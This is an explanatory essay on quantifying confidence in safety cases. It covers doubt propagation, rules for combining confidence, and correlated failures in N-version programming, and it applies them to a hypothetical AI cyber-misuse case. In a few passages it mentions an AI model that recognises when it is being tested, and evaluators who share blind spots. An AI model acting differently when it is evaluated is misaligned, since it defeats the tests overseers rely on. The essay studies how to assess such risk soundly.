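In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is conditional on the argument being sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong, and for a very small risk, this possibility can matter more than the risk itself.

To include it, let "ok" mean that the argument is sound. An accident can happen when the argument is sound or when it is not. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

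probability of an accident = P(accident and ok) + P(accident and not ok)

Each term equals the probability of the condition multiplied by the risk under that condition. This gives the total risk *R*:

*R* = P(ok) × *R*(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × *R*(not ok)

Suppose a safety case gives the risk as 0.00001, the assessors are 99% confident in the argument, and the risk would be 0.01 if the argument were wrong. The total risk is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.00011, which is eleven times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Making the stated risk a hundred times smaller would reduce the total only to about 0.0001, whereas raising confidence in the argument to 99.9% would reduce it to about 0.00002. Rushby's formula for a system that may be free of faults is the special case in which *R*(ok) is zero.

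The gap grows as the claims become more ambitious. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a claimed failure probability of one in a billion, held with 99% confidence, and a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 if the claim is false. The overall failure probability can then be as high as about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. The paper concludes that the risk one can reasonably assume in early operation hardly depends on the very low number that regulators accepted.

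The other two numbers are the weak point, because they will be judgements until companies and regulators study how often safety claims have failed and how badly. Strigini called for such studies in a 2024 paper with Bishop and Povyakalo. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), he says that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents "are so often wrong", which suggests that 99% confidence is a strong claim. Leaving the two numbers out is also a judgement, because using the stated risk as the total amounts to setting P(ok) to 1.

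### A worst-case bound

An assembler who has no idea how bad things could be if a claim is false can assume the worst. Let a producer be confident to degree 1 − *x* that a system's probability of failure on a demand is below *y*. In the worst case, the probability is almost *y* if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if the claim is false. The total cannot then exceed:

*y*(1 − *x*) + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

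If a result comes with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, the doubt *x* is 0.01 and the claimed probability *y* is 0.001, so the bound is about 0.011. The assembler can safely use 0.011 in her own calculation, but not 0.001. The doubt and the claimed probability contribute equally to the bound, and in practice the doubt is usually much larger.

Bishop and colleagues worked out this bound in 2011 partly because of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that regulators assessed in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler second system could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted that figure. At one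 stage, the reasoning seemed to be that the experts were reasonably confident in one in 10,000, so one in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. Under the formula, that would require 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000. It was never clear how confident the assessors were or how they handled their remaining doubt. Extensive testing after the reactor was licensed did support one in 1,000 with high confidence, so the regulators seem to have judged well. But someone reading the case at the time of the decision could not have worked out how much doubt it contained.

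The paper describes the bound as too conservative to be useful by itself. The bound falls quickly once the system has worked without failing, because a system that fails every time cannot pass even one test. If an expert starts out 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005, the bound is 0.0105 before any operation, 0.0030 after one successful demand and 0.00057 after 50. It never falls below 0.0005 unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. The successes count only if they are representative of real use, so 50 clean tests of an AI model that can tell when it is being tested would not justify the lower figures.

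Another way to improve the bound is to ask the producer for a fallback claim, which the 2024 paper recommends. Suppose the producer adds one sentence to the hand-off, saying it is 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.01 even if it is not below 0.001. The calculation then has to assume certain failure for only the remaining 5% of the doubt. The bound becomes 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1), or about 0.0016, almost seven times lower than the original 0.011. The producer is the right party to ask because producers usually know better than anyone else how badly their own work could mislead.

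### Calibration certificates

Measurement laboratories already pass on uncertainty routinely. A factory checks its scales against reference weights, which a calibration laboratory has compared with more accurate ones, and the chain continues up to a national standard. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, a calibration certificate must state the uncertainty of the measurement. The next laboratory combines this with the uncertainty of its own work, usually by the method in the international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. If the errors are independent, it adds the squares of the uncertainties and takes the square root. With 3 milligrams on the certificate and 4 milligrams from its own comparison, the laboratory must report 5 milligrams. The guide adds terms for related errors, and it includes uncertainties based on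 judgement as well as on repeated measurements.

This arrangement makes layering difficult, since a laboratory cannot treat the value it receives as exact. Safety cases could adopt the rule that a result without a statement of uncertainty is incomplete. The arithmetic is harder to adopt because it relies on a unit such as the milligram meaning the same thing at every link in the chain. In a safety case, "solved 3 of 60 tasks" becomes "gives attackers no meaningful help" and then "does not pose an unacceptable risk", and each change of meaning adds doubt that no certificate covers.

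### Modules and contracts

Safety engineers allow for such changes of meaning by dividing a large case into modules, often one for each supplier or component, and writing down what each module needs from the others. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants engineers to record the needs, dependencies and shared assumptions at each interface between modules. Whoever joins the modules must check that the assumptions are compatible. The assumptions can differ, as long as combining them does not narrow what the overall case claims to cover. The group warns that people easily overlook simple mismatches, such as different units of measurement. A similar mismatch would occur in AI testing if one team counted a task as solved when the model succeeded at the first attempt, and another counted it as solved when the model succeeded once in ten attempts.

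An interface can be written as a contract, which Graydon describes as pairs of assumptions and guarantees, and each pair should have a level of confidence. Some researchers express this confidence in subjective logic, which separates missing knowledge from probability. The evaluation team might state with 0.90 confidence that if no session lasts longer than an hour, the model gives skilled attackers no meaningful help with known attacks. The assembler knows that customers will let the assistant run for days, so the assumption is false for the planned use and she cannot use the 0.90. If she had received only the number, she could have used it without knowing that it didn't apply.

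Contracts between modules do not cover everything that can go wrong when the parts work together. One component may use up a resource that another needs, so that two arguments that are each correct alone fail together. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group therefore asks for a separate, higher-level argument about how the parts affect one another. In one of its example diagrams, three suppliers each provide an argument for their own component, and a box states the assumption that the three can validly be argued independently. This partly answers Feakins and colleagues' objection to dividing a case, because a reviewer can challenge the assumption directly. Some properties are still hard to divide between components. For example, if engineers guarantee the speed of the whole system by giving each component its own time limit, the result is likely to be too pessimistic.

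The more serious difficulty is that producers may mean different things by the same level of confidence. Graydon examined five ways of expressing confidence, including safety levels defined in standards, probability distributions and counts of eliminated defeaters, and found that none suited every use. He thought certifying components separately was especially demanding because everyone must understand the scale in the same way. A contract makes the assumptions behind two figures of 0.90 comparable, but one producer may still be better than the other at judging its own confidence.

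### Copying an argument or importing its conclusion

Bloomfield and Rushby compare copying a supplier's whole argument into the case to using a macro in programming, which inserts a block of code wherever its name appears. Importing only the confidence in the top claim is more like calling a subroutine, which runs elsewhere and returns a result. This second approach may be the only option if the supplier wants to keep its methods secret.

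But an assembler who imports only a figure from each supplier cannot see what evidence the suppliers share. Suppose the internal team and the outside evaluator both relied on the same scoring program. An assembler who copied both arguments would find the program in each of them. With only the figures, 0.90 and 0.85, she would have two apparently separate findings. She also could not tell which doubt in a supplier's argument most affected its conclusion, so she would not know where more testing would help most. If someone later found a fault in the scoring program, she would have to ask every supplier whether it mattered.

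The hand-off in the table is a compromise in which the assembler imports the figure with its assumptions, shared tools and open defeaters, while the producer keeps the full argument. This works as long as the assembler can get the full argument when two hand-offs list the same tool, or when the top claim depends heavily on one figure. Secrecy need not prevent that access. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that researchers show sensitive material to vetted outsiders and keep a public record of what they withhold and why. Writing the interfaces takes considerable effort in high-risk systems, so it makes sense to divide a case only where a separate producer or the prospect of later changes justifies that effort.

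### What alignment papers provide

Navaie also offers some evidence on how much of this information AI alignment researchers already publish. In a pilot study, one person coded ten alignment papers for five practices. Nine of the ten met the criterion for stating residual risk or uncertainty (95% interval 59.6% to 98.2%), but the criterion required only a substantive discussion of limitations. A paragraph admitting that the experiments covered a single model could have been enough, so the result doesn't show that 90% of alignment papers report their uncertainty well. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

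Navaie's separate audit of eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023 used a stricter measure. For full marks on uncertainty, a paper needed a structured list of its assumptions, known unknowns and possible failures. It also needed a statement of the remaining risk that included what would prove it wrong and, where applicable, an analysis of calibration or sensitivity. All eight papers scored zero, meaning none had even a partial version. But the audit was meant to test the scoring method. Navaie did not choose the papers at random, one author did most of the scoring, and a second person checked only three papers. Even in a random sample, zero out of eight would be compatible with as many as 32% of papers having at least a partial version.

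Neither sample shows how often alignment papers now include structured statements of uncertainty. The full version of the pilot, with at least 30 papers and two coders, will not show this either if it keeps the same criterion, which counts discussions of limitations. Navaie also proposes applying the stricter scoring to a random sample of at least 30 papers, which would give a first estimate.

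## Choosing a rule to carry confidence up the argument

Even with a complete hand-off for each subclaim, the assembler has to combine confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 into one figure for the top claim. Her answer depends heavily on the rule she uses. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate results between 0.55 and 0.997 from these same three numbers. In December 2025, they published a method for choosing among the rules.

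An assessor who follows the method first decides whether the argument is sound. She then estimates her confidence in each piece of evidence and works up the argument one step at a time. At each step, she picks a calculation that suits how the subclaims are related and multiplies the result by her confidence in the sideclaim.

### Soundness before arithmetic

Soundness is a yes-or-no judgement. Every claim must follow from its subclaims and sideclaim, and the evidence must be strong enough for assessors to accept the claims that rest directly on it. Assessors must also have dealt with the defeaters so thoroughly that no credible new information would change their verdict. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) already restricted probabilities to arguments that had passed this check. They saw the probabilities as useful mainly for deciding how much effort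 to save on less critical systems and for assessing residual doubts.

In the imaginary company, the method would stop here because the evaluation team's hand-off lists two open defeaters, one about easy tasks and one about the model recognising the tests. The assembler must get these resolved, or accept them as residual doubts, before she calculates anything.

Small residual doubts can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that analyses code, where ten unresolved warnings might be tolerable but a hundred might not. Once she has accepted a doubt, she can leave it out of the calculation as negligible or enter her confidence that it will have no effect. She could hardly call the doubt about recognised tests negligible. The calculations below assume that the company has settled both defeaters and that the three figures have not changed.

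The assessor next puts a number on the evidence. In the evaluation team's case, this is the probability that the model gives attackers no meaningful help, given that it solved 3 of 60 tasks. She multiplies it by her confidence in any sideclaim, for example that the scoring program recognises every success. If the inference is weaker than she would like, she can multiply by a further factor. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the subclaim has a confidence of 0.8, the sideclaim 0.9 and the inference a factor of 0.95, so confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. They leave the factor to the assessor's judgement, so two careful assessors could get different results from the same evidence.

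### Why one rule does not suit every step

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend two rules for the whole argument. One multiplies the confidence in all the subclaims, and the other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Barrett and colleagues point out that both rules need only basic arithmetic, so a decision-maker without technical training can check the result by hand.

But both rules give a lower figure with every added claim. If a case rests on 100 claims, each with a confidence of 0.99, multiplying gives about 0.37, and adding the doubts gives 0. How the engineers arrange the argument also makes little difference to the result. Bloomfield and Rushby concluded that the results were too low to be very useful, and no longer recommend either rule for general use.

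They trace the problem to a difference between logic and probability. In a logical check, assessors treat all subclaims alike, because each must be true. But engineers may have added them for different reasons. Suppose a team wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging code that a fault could activate. It is 0.95 confident of this from testing. It then uses a second tool to analyse the code without running it, which gives a confidence of 0.90. Multiplying the two gives 0.855, so the extra evidence appears to make the claim less believable. Multiplying is unsuitable here because the second piece of evidence is meant to catch what the first missed.

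In other arguments, a low figure is correct. If a system is safe only when 100 separate things are all true, a confidence of 0.99 in each is not very reassuring. Low results are therefore a good reason to abandon multiplication when subclaims back each other up, but not when the top claim needs all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby still multiply confidences for steps that depend on one another in sequence. They also suggest both old rules as supplementary checks, because a sharp fall in confidence can show an assessor where to investigate.

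### Seven answers from three figures

To see where the different answers come from, imagine 1,000 scenarios that are equally likely given everything the company knows. The subclaim about known attacks is false in 100 of them, the one about new attacks in 150, and the one about attacks outside the task in 200. These totals don't show how much the three groups overlap, or whether the top claim needs all three subclaims or only one.

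Suppose it needs all three. If the groups do not overlap at all, 450 scenarios contain a false subclaim and 550 do not. This is the sum-of-doubts rule:

1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) = 0.55

Any overlap would reduce the 450, so the confidence that all three subclaims are true is at least 0.55, however the doubts are related. It also has an upper limit. Even if the two smaller groups lie entirely inside the largest, 200 bad scenarios remain, so the confidence cannot exceed 0.80. Limits of this kind, which follow from the separate probabilities alone, are called Fréchet bounds. For two claims A and B, they come from the ordinary formula for the probability that at least one is true:

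P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Since no probability can exceed one, P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. It is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), because whenever both claims are true, the less likely one is true. Applying the lower limit twice to the company's figures gives 0.90 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75 and then 0.75 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.55.

An assembler who knows more about the subclaims can give a more exact answer. If they are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change her confidence in the others, she can multiply: 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.612. If they build on one another, she can use a conditional chain:

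P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A is true) × P(C if A and B are true)

This requires two figures that nobody has given her. For the first, she could ask the outside evaluator how confident it would be that the model cannot devise new attacks if it knew that the model gave no meaningful help with known ones. This might well be higher than 0.85, since a model that is poor at known attacks seems less likely to invent new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby use 0.89 for this figure and 0.95 for the other, which gives 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761.

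If any one of the subclaims would instead be enough to establish the top claim, the evidence fails to establish it only if all three subclaims are false. If the doubts are independent, the probability of this is 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.003, so confidence in the top claim is 0.997. Bloomfield and Rushby call this rule the product of doubts and use it for diverse evidence, such as the testing and analysis of the program. In that example, it gives a confidence of 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.995.

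Subclaims supported by diverse evidence can still be false together. If the other two subclaims are also false in all 100 scenarios where the claim about known attacks is false, confidence is only 0.90. This is another Fréchet bound, the lowest possible probability that at least one subclaim is true, and it always equals the highest confidence in any single subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest it as a cautious fallback for an assessor who cannot justify independence. The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is weak. With two subclaims at 0.49 each, the product of doubts gives 0.74, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.98.

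The remaining two answers are averages. Suppose a drone's next flight will take place in clear weather, rain or fog, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its engineers are 0.90 confident that it will land safely in clear weather, 0.85 in rain and 0.80 in fog. Their confidence in a safe landing on this flight is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.865. (Bloomfield and Rushby's table gives this result, but its calculation swaps the confidence figures for rain and fog, which would give 0.86.) If the three conditions were equally likely, the result would be the plain average, 0.85.

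| Rule | Calculation | Result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | The top claim needs every subclaim. The result is a minimum, whatever the relation between the doubts. |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | The top claim needs every subclaim, and they are independent. |
| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The top claim needs every subclaim, and each figure takes the earlier subclaims as true. |
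| Average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) ÷ 3 | 0.85 | One of three equally likely situations will arise, and each subclaim covers one of them. |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | One of three situations will arise, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. |
| Full overlap | The highest of the three | 0.90 | Any one subclaim is enough, and the doubts overlap as much as they can. |
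| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | Any one subclaim is enough, and the doubts are independent. |

For the imaginary company, 0.997 is clearly wrong, because it would mean that a search through programmers' logs could show by itself that the model cannot devise new kinds of attack. The averages seem more suitable, because Bloomfield and Rushby recommend them for arguments that divide a system's risks by hazard or by component, and the company's argument looks like one of these. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, including both hazards occurring together. With confidence figures of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, the weighted average is 0.905.

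That result cannot be the probability that all three subclaims are true, since that probability cannot exceed 0.80, the probability of one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby picture the doubt about a claim as a collection of concerns, each a scenario where the claim is false. Evidence removes some of these concerns. In this calculation, the 0.80 is the share of concerns about one hazard that the evidence has removed, and the weight is that hazard's share of all concerns. But the company's three producers reported the probability that a claim is true. An average of those probabilities could help the assembler see how well the evidence covers the risks overall, though it would overstate her confidence that nothing is wrong unless only one of the risks could arise.

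Her answer should therefore lie between 0.55 and 0.80 before she considers the sideclaim. The top claim could still be true if one of the subclaims were false. For instance, the model might help attackers when its safeguards are off, but the safeguards might block that help when they are on. But the case contains no evidence about this, so she has no basis for a higher figure.

Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors who do not know how the subclaims are related to try several possibilities and investigate further if the difference matters. If the company requires a confidence of 0.95, the difference does not matter yet, because even 0.80 is too low. For more complicated relations, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which others.

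### Confidence in the sideclaim

The calculation so far has left out the sideclaim that the three subclaims cover every way the model could add to cyber risk, which amounts to treating it as certain. If the assembler is 0.90 confident in the sideclaim, Bloomfield and Rushby's method multiplies the earlier product of 0.612 by 0.90, giving about 0.55. This step also assumes that the sideclaim is independent of the subclaims. To get a minimum that holds however the four claims are related, she must add the sideclaim's doubt to the other three. The total doubt is then 0.55, so the minimum confidence is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

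Multiplication also assigns zero confidence to the parent claim whenever the sideclaim is false. This is reasonable if the sideclaim says that a list of hazards is complete, because the case does not address any missing hazards. It is too pessimistic if the sideclaim concerns only the relation between two pieces of evidence. In the unreachable code example, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined 0.995 by a confidence of 0.90 that the testing and the analysis are diverse and independent. The result is just under 0.90, and they comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

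But the team already had 0.95 from testing alone, and it can still rely on that figure if the two methods turn out to share a weakness. Its overall confidence is therefore at least 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 0.99. An assessor should ask how much support would remain if the sideclaim were false, and multiply by the confidence in the sideclaim only if none would remain.

### A trial on a cyber-misuse case

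Barrett and colleagues tried the two older rules in February 2025, before the new method existed. They took a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse, with the claim that it would take at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline. Three subclaims supported it:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of the detection.
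- The company takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

For illustration, they assumed that the evidence gave these subclaims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Allowing for the sideclaims on the evidence lowered these to 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56. The doubts then added up to more than 1, so the sum-of-doubts rule gave a confidence of 0. Multiplying the three lowered probabilities gave about 0.2.

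They also worked out what it would take to reach 0.95. The calculation had seven inputs: a probability for each of the three pieces of evidence, a sideclaim for each, and a sideclaim for the step that joined them. If every input has the same value *p*, the two rules require:

- sum of doubts: 7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* is about 0.9929
- product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is about 0.9927

Each input therefore needs a confidence of about 99.3%. The rules almost agree because a total doubt of 0.05, shared equally among seven inputs, leaves each with about 0.007. With 70 inputs, each would have about a tenth of that. Barrett and colleagues thought even 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach because people understand frontier AI so poorly, and the seven inputs covered only a fragment of a much larger case. They assumed the initial probabilities, so the results of 0 and 0.2 do not estimate any system's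 safety. The confidence each input needs does not depend on those assumptions, so it is the more important result.

In deriving the sum-of-doubts rule, Barrett and colleagues wrongly wrote that it assumes independent claims and that the total doubt equals the sum when the individual doubts are independent. The rule gives a valid minimum for confidence without any such assumption, and it is exact when the doubts are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can be true together. For example, if doubts of 0.10 and 0.15 are mutually exclusive, the chance that at least one is true is 0.25. If they are independent, both are true with probability 0.015, so the chance that at least one is true is 0.235. The mistake did not affect the calculations, but an assembler who believed it might abandon the rule when she does not know how the errors in her evidence are related, which is when she needs it.

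Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined the example with their new method. They decided that the subclaims formed a sequence, because updating the case follows detection and taking the system offline follows both, so they chose the conditional chain rule. They treated the original figures as already conditional and multiplied them: 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218. This confirmed the low result from their earlier rule, which they had withdrawn because it gave low results.

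They call this calculation exact, but it is exact only if whoever estimated the 0.81 assumed that detection had succeeded, and only for the probability that all three deadlines are met. The company could detect an attack in two days, update the case in three and take the system offline in one, which would miss the first deadline but still meet the seven-day limit. Barrett and colleagues had noticed that a quick update would leave more time for the last step. The figure of 0.218 is therefore a minimum for the probability of meeting the seven-day limit.

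### Tests with implausible results

A rule can be mathematically correct and still mislead people who use it on real arguments. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques that other researchers had proposed. Most were based on Bayesian networks or on Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents missing knowledge separately from belief. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the example to see whether the result remained plausible. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, to avoid being accused of misusing the technique.

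Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. They could not test the other three this way, because two came without an example they could reproduce and the third's example did not suit such changes. Bloomfield and Rushby answered the criticisms even though their newer method was not among the twelve, because some of its rules resemble the ones that failed.

In one group of tests, Graydon and Holloway placed a serious weakness among many strengths. They took an argument about 21 hazards and supposed that engineers had entered the wrong premises into a proof checker, so the proof about one hazard did not show what the engineers thought. The score for that evidence fell from 0.80 to 0.05. The score for the whole system, an average over the hazards, fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the technique would still have accepted the argument.

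Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach the arithmetic in such a case, because nobody could judge a subclaim with so little support to be true, so the argument would fail the soundness check. This reply depends entirely on the check, since they accept that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. The check works for a score of 0.05, but less extreme cases are harder. Suppose assessors accept twenty subclaims as true, with a confidence of 0.99 in nineteen and 0.70 in the last. The average is about 0.98, whereas the product is about 0.58. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to reveal weakly supported subclaims, but someone who sees only the average will not notice this one.

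Another test concerned how analysts divide up an argument. As Bloomfield and Rushby restate it, a claim has two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Analysts then split the stronger subclaim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%. The average of all eleven rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They say that arguments usually divide along natural lines, and that dividing the evidence changes confidence. If engineers split a test campaign into ten parts, each part is smaller and justifies less confidence than the whole. This is true of split evidence, but analysts can also split a claim without splitting the evidence. If they are 95% confident that a system handles all ten hazards, they must be at least 95% confident that it handles each one.

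The weighted average provides a better answer. The original subclaim had half the total weight, so its ten parts should share that half, with 0.05 each. The result is then 10 × 0.05 × 95% + 0.5 × 50%, which is still 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway had considered this answer and observed that the published techniques gave no guidance on choosing weights, and that every example with weighted hazards weighted them equally. They also warned against dismissing such tests as unrealistic, because the settings came from the inventors' examples.

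One of Graydon and Holloway's results in this group is wrong. They merged nineteen of the 21 hazards into one and reported that the system's score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. They appear to have added the scores of the three remaining hazards but divided by 21 instead of three, which would have given 0.555. How analysts count hazards still changes the score considerably, but far less than Graydon and Holloway reported.

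A third kind of test varied the confidence that the list of hazards was complete. A published example assumed 85% and calculated 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, which meant the analysts were almost certain that the list was incomplete, but confidence in the system's safety fell only to 86.4%. It fell so little because the example used a table of probabilities that made the premises at least 80% likely to be adequate even if the list was incomplete. The technique's inventors had described the table as "very arbitrary".

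Bloomfield and Rushby again say that the argument would fail the soundness check, but they also have a second defence that does not depend on that check. In their method, the completeness of the hazard list is a sideclaim, so an assessor multiplies by her confidence in it. With 90% confidence in the combined subclaims, the result is 76.5% if her confidence in the sideclaim is 85%, and less than 0.1% if it is 0.1%. (They mistakenly give Graydon and Holloway's low figure as 0.01%, which does not affect the argument.) This reply is convincing because the top claim loses nearly all its support even if nobody checks for soundness.

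Rules that multiply have the opposite weakness. Graydon and Holloway considered twenty hazards and assumed high confidence that engineers had dealt with three of them, and very high confidence or certainty for the other seventeen. Multiplying these figures gave very low confidence that the system was safe. The result was similar when there was evidence that one of the hazards remained dangerous, so a regulator could not use it to tell an ordinary, imperfect system from one with a known fault. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this criticism and cite it as one reason they no longer recommend the product in general.

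The soundness check therefore matters most for the averages, which can hide a bad subclaim, and least for the product and the sum of doubts, which cannot. Even with the check, the assessor needs the right rule to work out how much doubt has accumulated across the subclaims. If assessors accept a subclaim only when they are at least 95% confident in it, no single subclaim can be very weak. But twenty subclaims at 95%, if they are independent and the top claim needs all of them, give a confidence of only about 0.36.

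Nobody has yet shown that any of these rules gives trustworthy results in practice. Graydon and Holloway found empirical evidence for only two of the twelve techniques. For the first, 31 master's students assessed small arguments, and the technique's results differed from theirs by roughly one category on the rating scale. The students' answers varied by nearly as much when they assessed the same argument twice, and the study's researchers had tuned the technique using the same answers they compared it with. For the second, 21 safety experts watched a presentation, and 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate.

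Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with derivations and worked examples, but not with a trial on real users. Graydon and Holloway proposed a suitable trial, in which several teams would write acceptable arguments for the same system and the researchers would compare the resulting confidence figures. If the figures differed widely, they would depend more on how each team had drawn its argument than on the system's safety.

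## Combining evidence whose errors are related

The product of doubts gave the assembler 0.997, the highest of her seven answers, but it is valid only if the errors in the evidence are independent. Using separate producers doesn't guarantee this, even if an internal team and an outside evaluator never compare notes. Software engineers assumed that separately written programs would have unrelated errors, and the best-known experiment on the question contradicted them.

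Related errors can make a conclusion stronger or weaker than it would be if the errors were independent. When doubts tend to occur together, multiplying the confidences in subclaims understates confidence in a top claim that needs all of them, while multiplying the doubts about several pieces of evidence for the same claim overstates confidence in it. The second mistake is more dangerous, and most of the research concerns it.

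### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, programmers separately write several versions of a program to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the output that most of them agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. The signals turned red if the two programs disagreed, but this check could not catch a mistake that both programs made.

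Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar reflections whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

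The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more would have failed together on fewer than one of the million inputs on average, but they did so on 704, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. A version from the University of California at Irvine failed on all 323 inputs on which one University of Virginia version failed.

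Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with the program's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of any problem are harder than others, and that compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes while leaving the common ones. When they asked the programmers which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

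The experiment used students, one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They concluded only that N-version programming could be less reliable than the usual calculation predicts, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The question has practical importance again because language models have made extra versions easier to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.

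### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The students did not need to copy from each other, or to have had the same teachers, for their programs to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that differences in the difficulty of the inputs are enough. They measure an input's difficulty by the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. If *d* is the difficulty of a randomly chosen input, the chance that one randomly chosen program fails is the average of *d*. Two programmers who work separately both fail on a given input with probability *d* × *d*, so over all inputs:

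probability that both fail = average of *d*² = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*

The first term on the right is the chance that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it adds to the chance that both programs fail.

Suppose two evaluators look for dangerous behaviour in an AI model, and each misses 10% of cases. If all cases were equally hard to spot, both evaluators would miss the same case 1% of the time. But suppose 80% of cases are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each evaluator has a 50% chance of missing any given case in the remaining 20%. Each still misses 10% overall, but both miss 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, so the second evaluator catches only half of what the first missed.

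Joint failures can be far more common than independence predicts, even when no input makes most programs fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about four in 100 million inputs. In the example, they fail together on about six in a million, roughly 145 times as often. Keeping a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion inputs would take 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

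Extra programs still help in this example, since a vote among five fails about a hundredth as often as one program. But if most programmers get certain inputs wrong, adding programs to the vote makes failure on those inputs more likely. Similarly, if 60% of evaluators would overlook a certain kind of danger, a majority of three evaluators would overlook it about 65% of the time.

The result is an average over all the pairs of programs that people might have written. Two particular programs may fail on completely different inputs, but somebody would have to show this for that pair. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show it for extremely reliable software. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 inputs and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in ten billion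 inputs, and checking that would take tens of billions of tests.

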